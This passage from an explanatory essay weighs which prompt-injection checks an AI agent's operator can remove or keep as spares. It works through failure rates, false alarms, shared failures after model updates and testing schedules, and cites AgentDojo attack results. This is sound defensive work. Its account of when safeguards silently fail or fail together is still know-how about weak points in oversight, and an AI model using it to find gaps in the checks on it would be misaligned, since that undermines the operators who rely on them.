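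Some written rules may also be unnecessary because the model already behaves as they require. When So and colleagues removed a simulated shop's instructions to confirm changes, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. Without any safeguard, four attacks in AgentDojo succeeded in only 6 of 240 runs. Deleting such a rule saves a little text and probably does no harm with that model, but the operator would need to repeat the test with any model that replaces it.

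These arguments support deleting checks that are resource-intensive, irrelevant or harmful. They give less support for deleting a check that uses few resources and could block attacks if the core failed.

### Choosing a spare for the five-check defense

The five-check defense has two cores: {A}, which blocks all three attacks, and {B, C, D}, in which each check blocks a different one. As before, A takes 1,000 milliseconds and each of the others takes 1. Suppose also that each check, independently of the others, is silently broken 1% of the time and blocks 1% of harmless requests when it works. The false-alarm figures leave out the small effect of broken checks.

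| Checks kept | Margin | Time the set is insufficient | Average attack success | Harmless requests blocked | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.0% | 1,000 ms |
| A, B | 1 | 1.00% | 0.67% | 2.0% | 1,001 ms |
| B, C, D | 1 | 2.97% | 1.00% | 3.0% | 3 ms |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 3.9% | 1,003 ms |

Adding one spare to {A} does not raise the margin. If the spare is B and A breaks, B still blocks attack 1, but the other two attacks get through. Surviving the loss of A requires B, C and D together. The core {B, C, D} needs only A as a spare, because A can replace any of them. E blocks nothing, so it is useless as a spare for either core.

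The delay from adding a backup also depends on which checks the operator already runs. Adding B, C and D to A takes 3 extra milliseconds, while adding A to B, C and D takes more than 300 times as long.

False alarms may matter more than the delay. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack and the operator is choosing between {A} and {A, B, C, D}. Over a million requests, the larger set stops about ten more attacks on average but blocks about 29,000 more harmless requests. The larger set is worth using only if one successful attack is worse than about 3,000 false alarms. This could easily be true for an agent that transfers money, but is probably false for one that suggests recipes.

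The spare checks provide less protection if all four checks can fail together. If a model update disables all four 0.5% of the time, the larger set is insufficient at least that often, instead of 0.03% of the time, and it still raises the same number of false alarms. Using ordinary code for B, C and D would remove this shared cause of failure, even if A remained a language model.

An operator can also keep only {A} and test it more often. If A breaks twice a year and the operator tests it monthly, it stays broken for about 15 days each time, or 8% of the year in total. Daily tests reduce this to about 0.3% without adding false alarms. The operator should also test A whenever the model changes.
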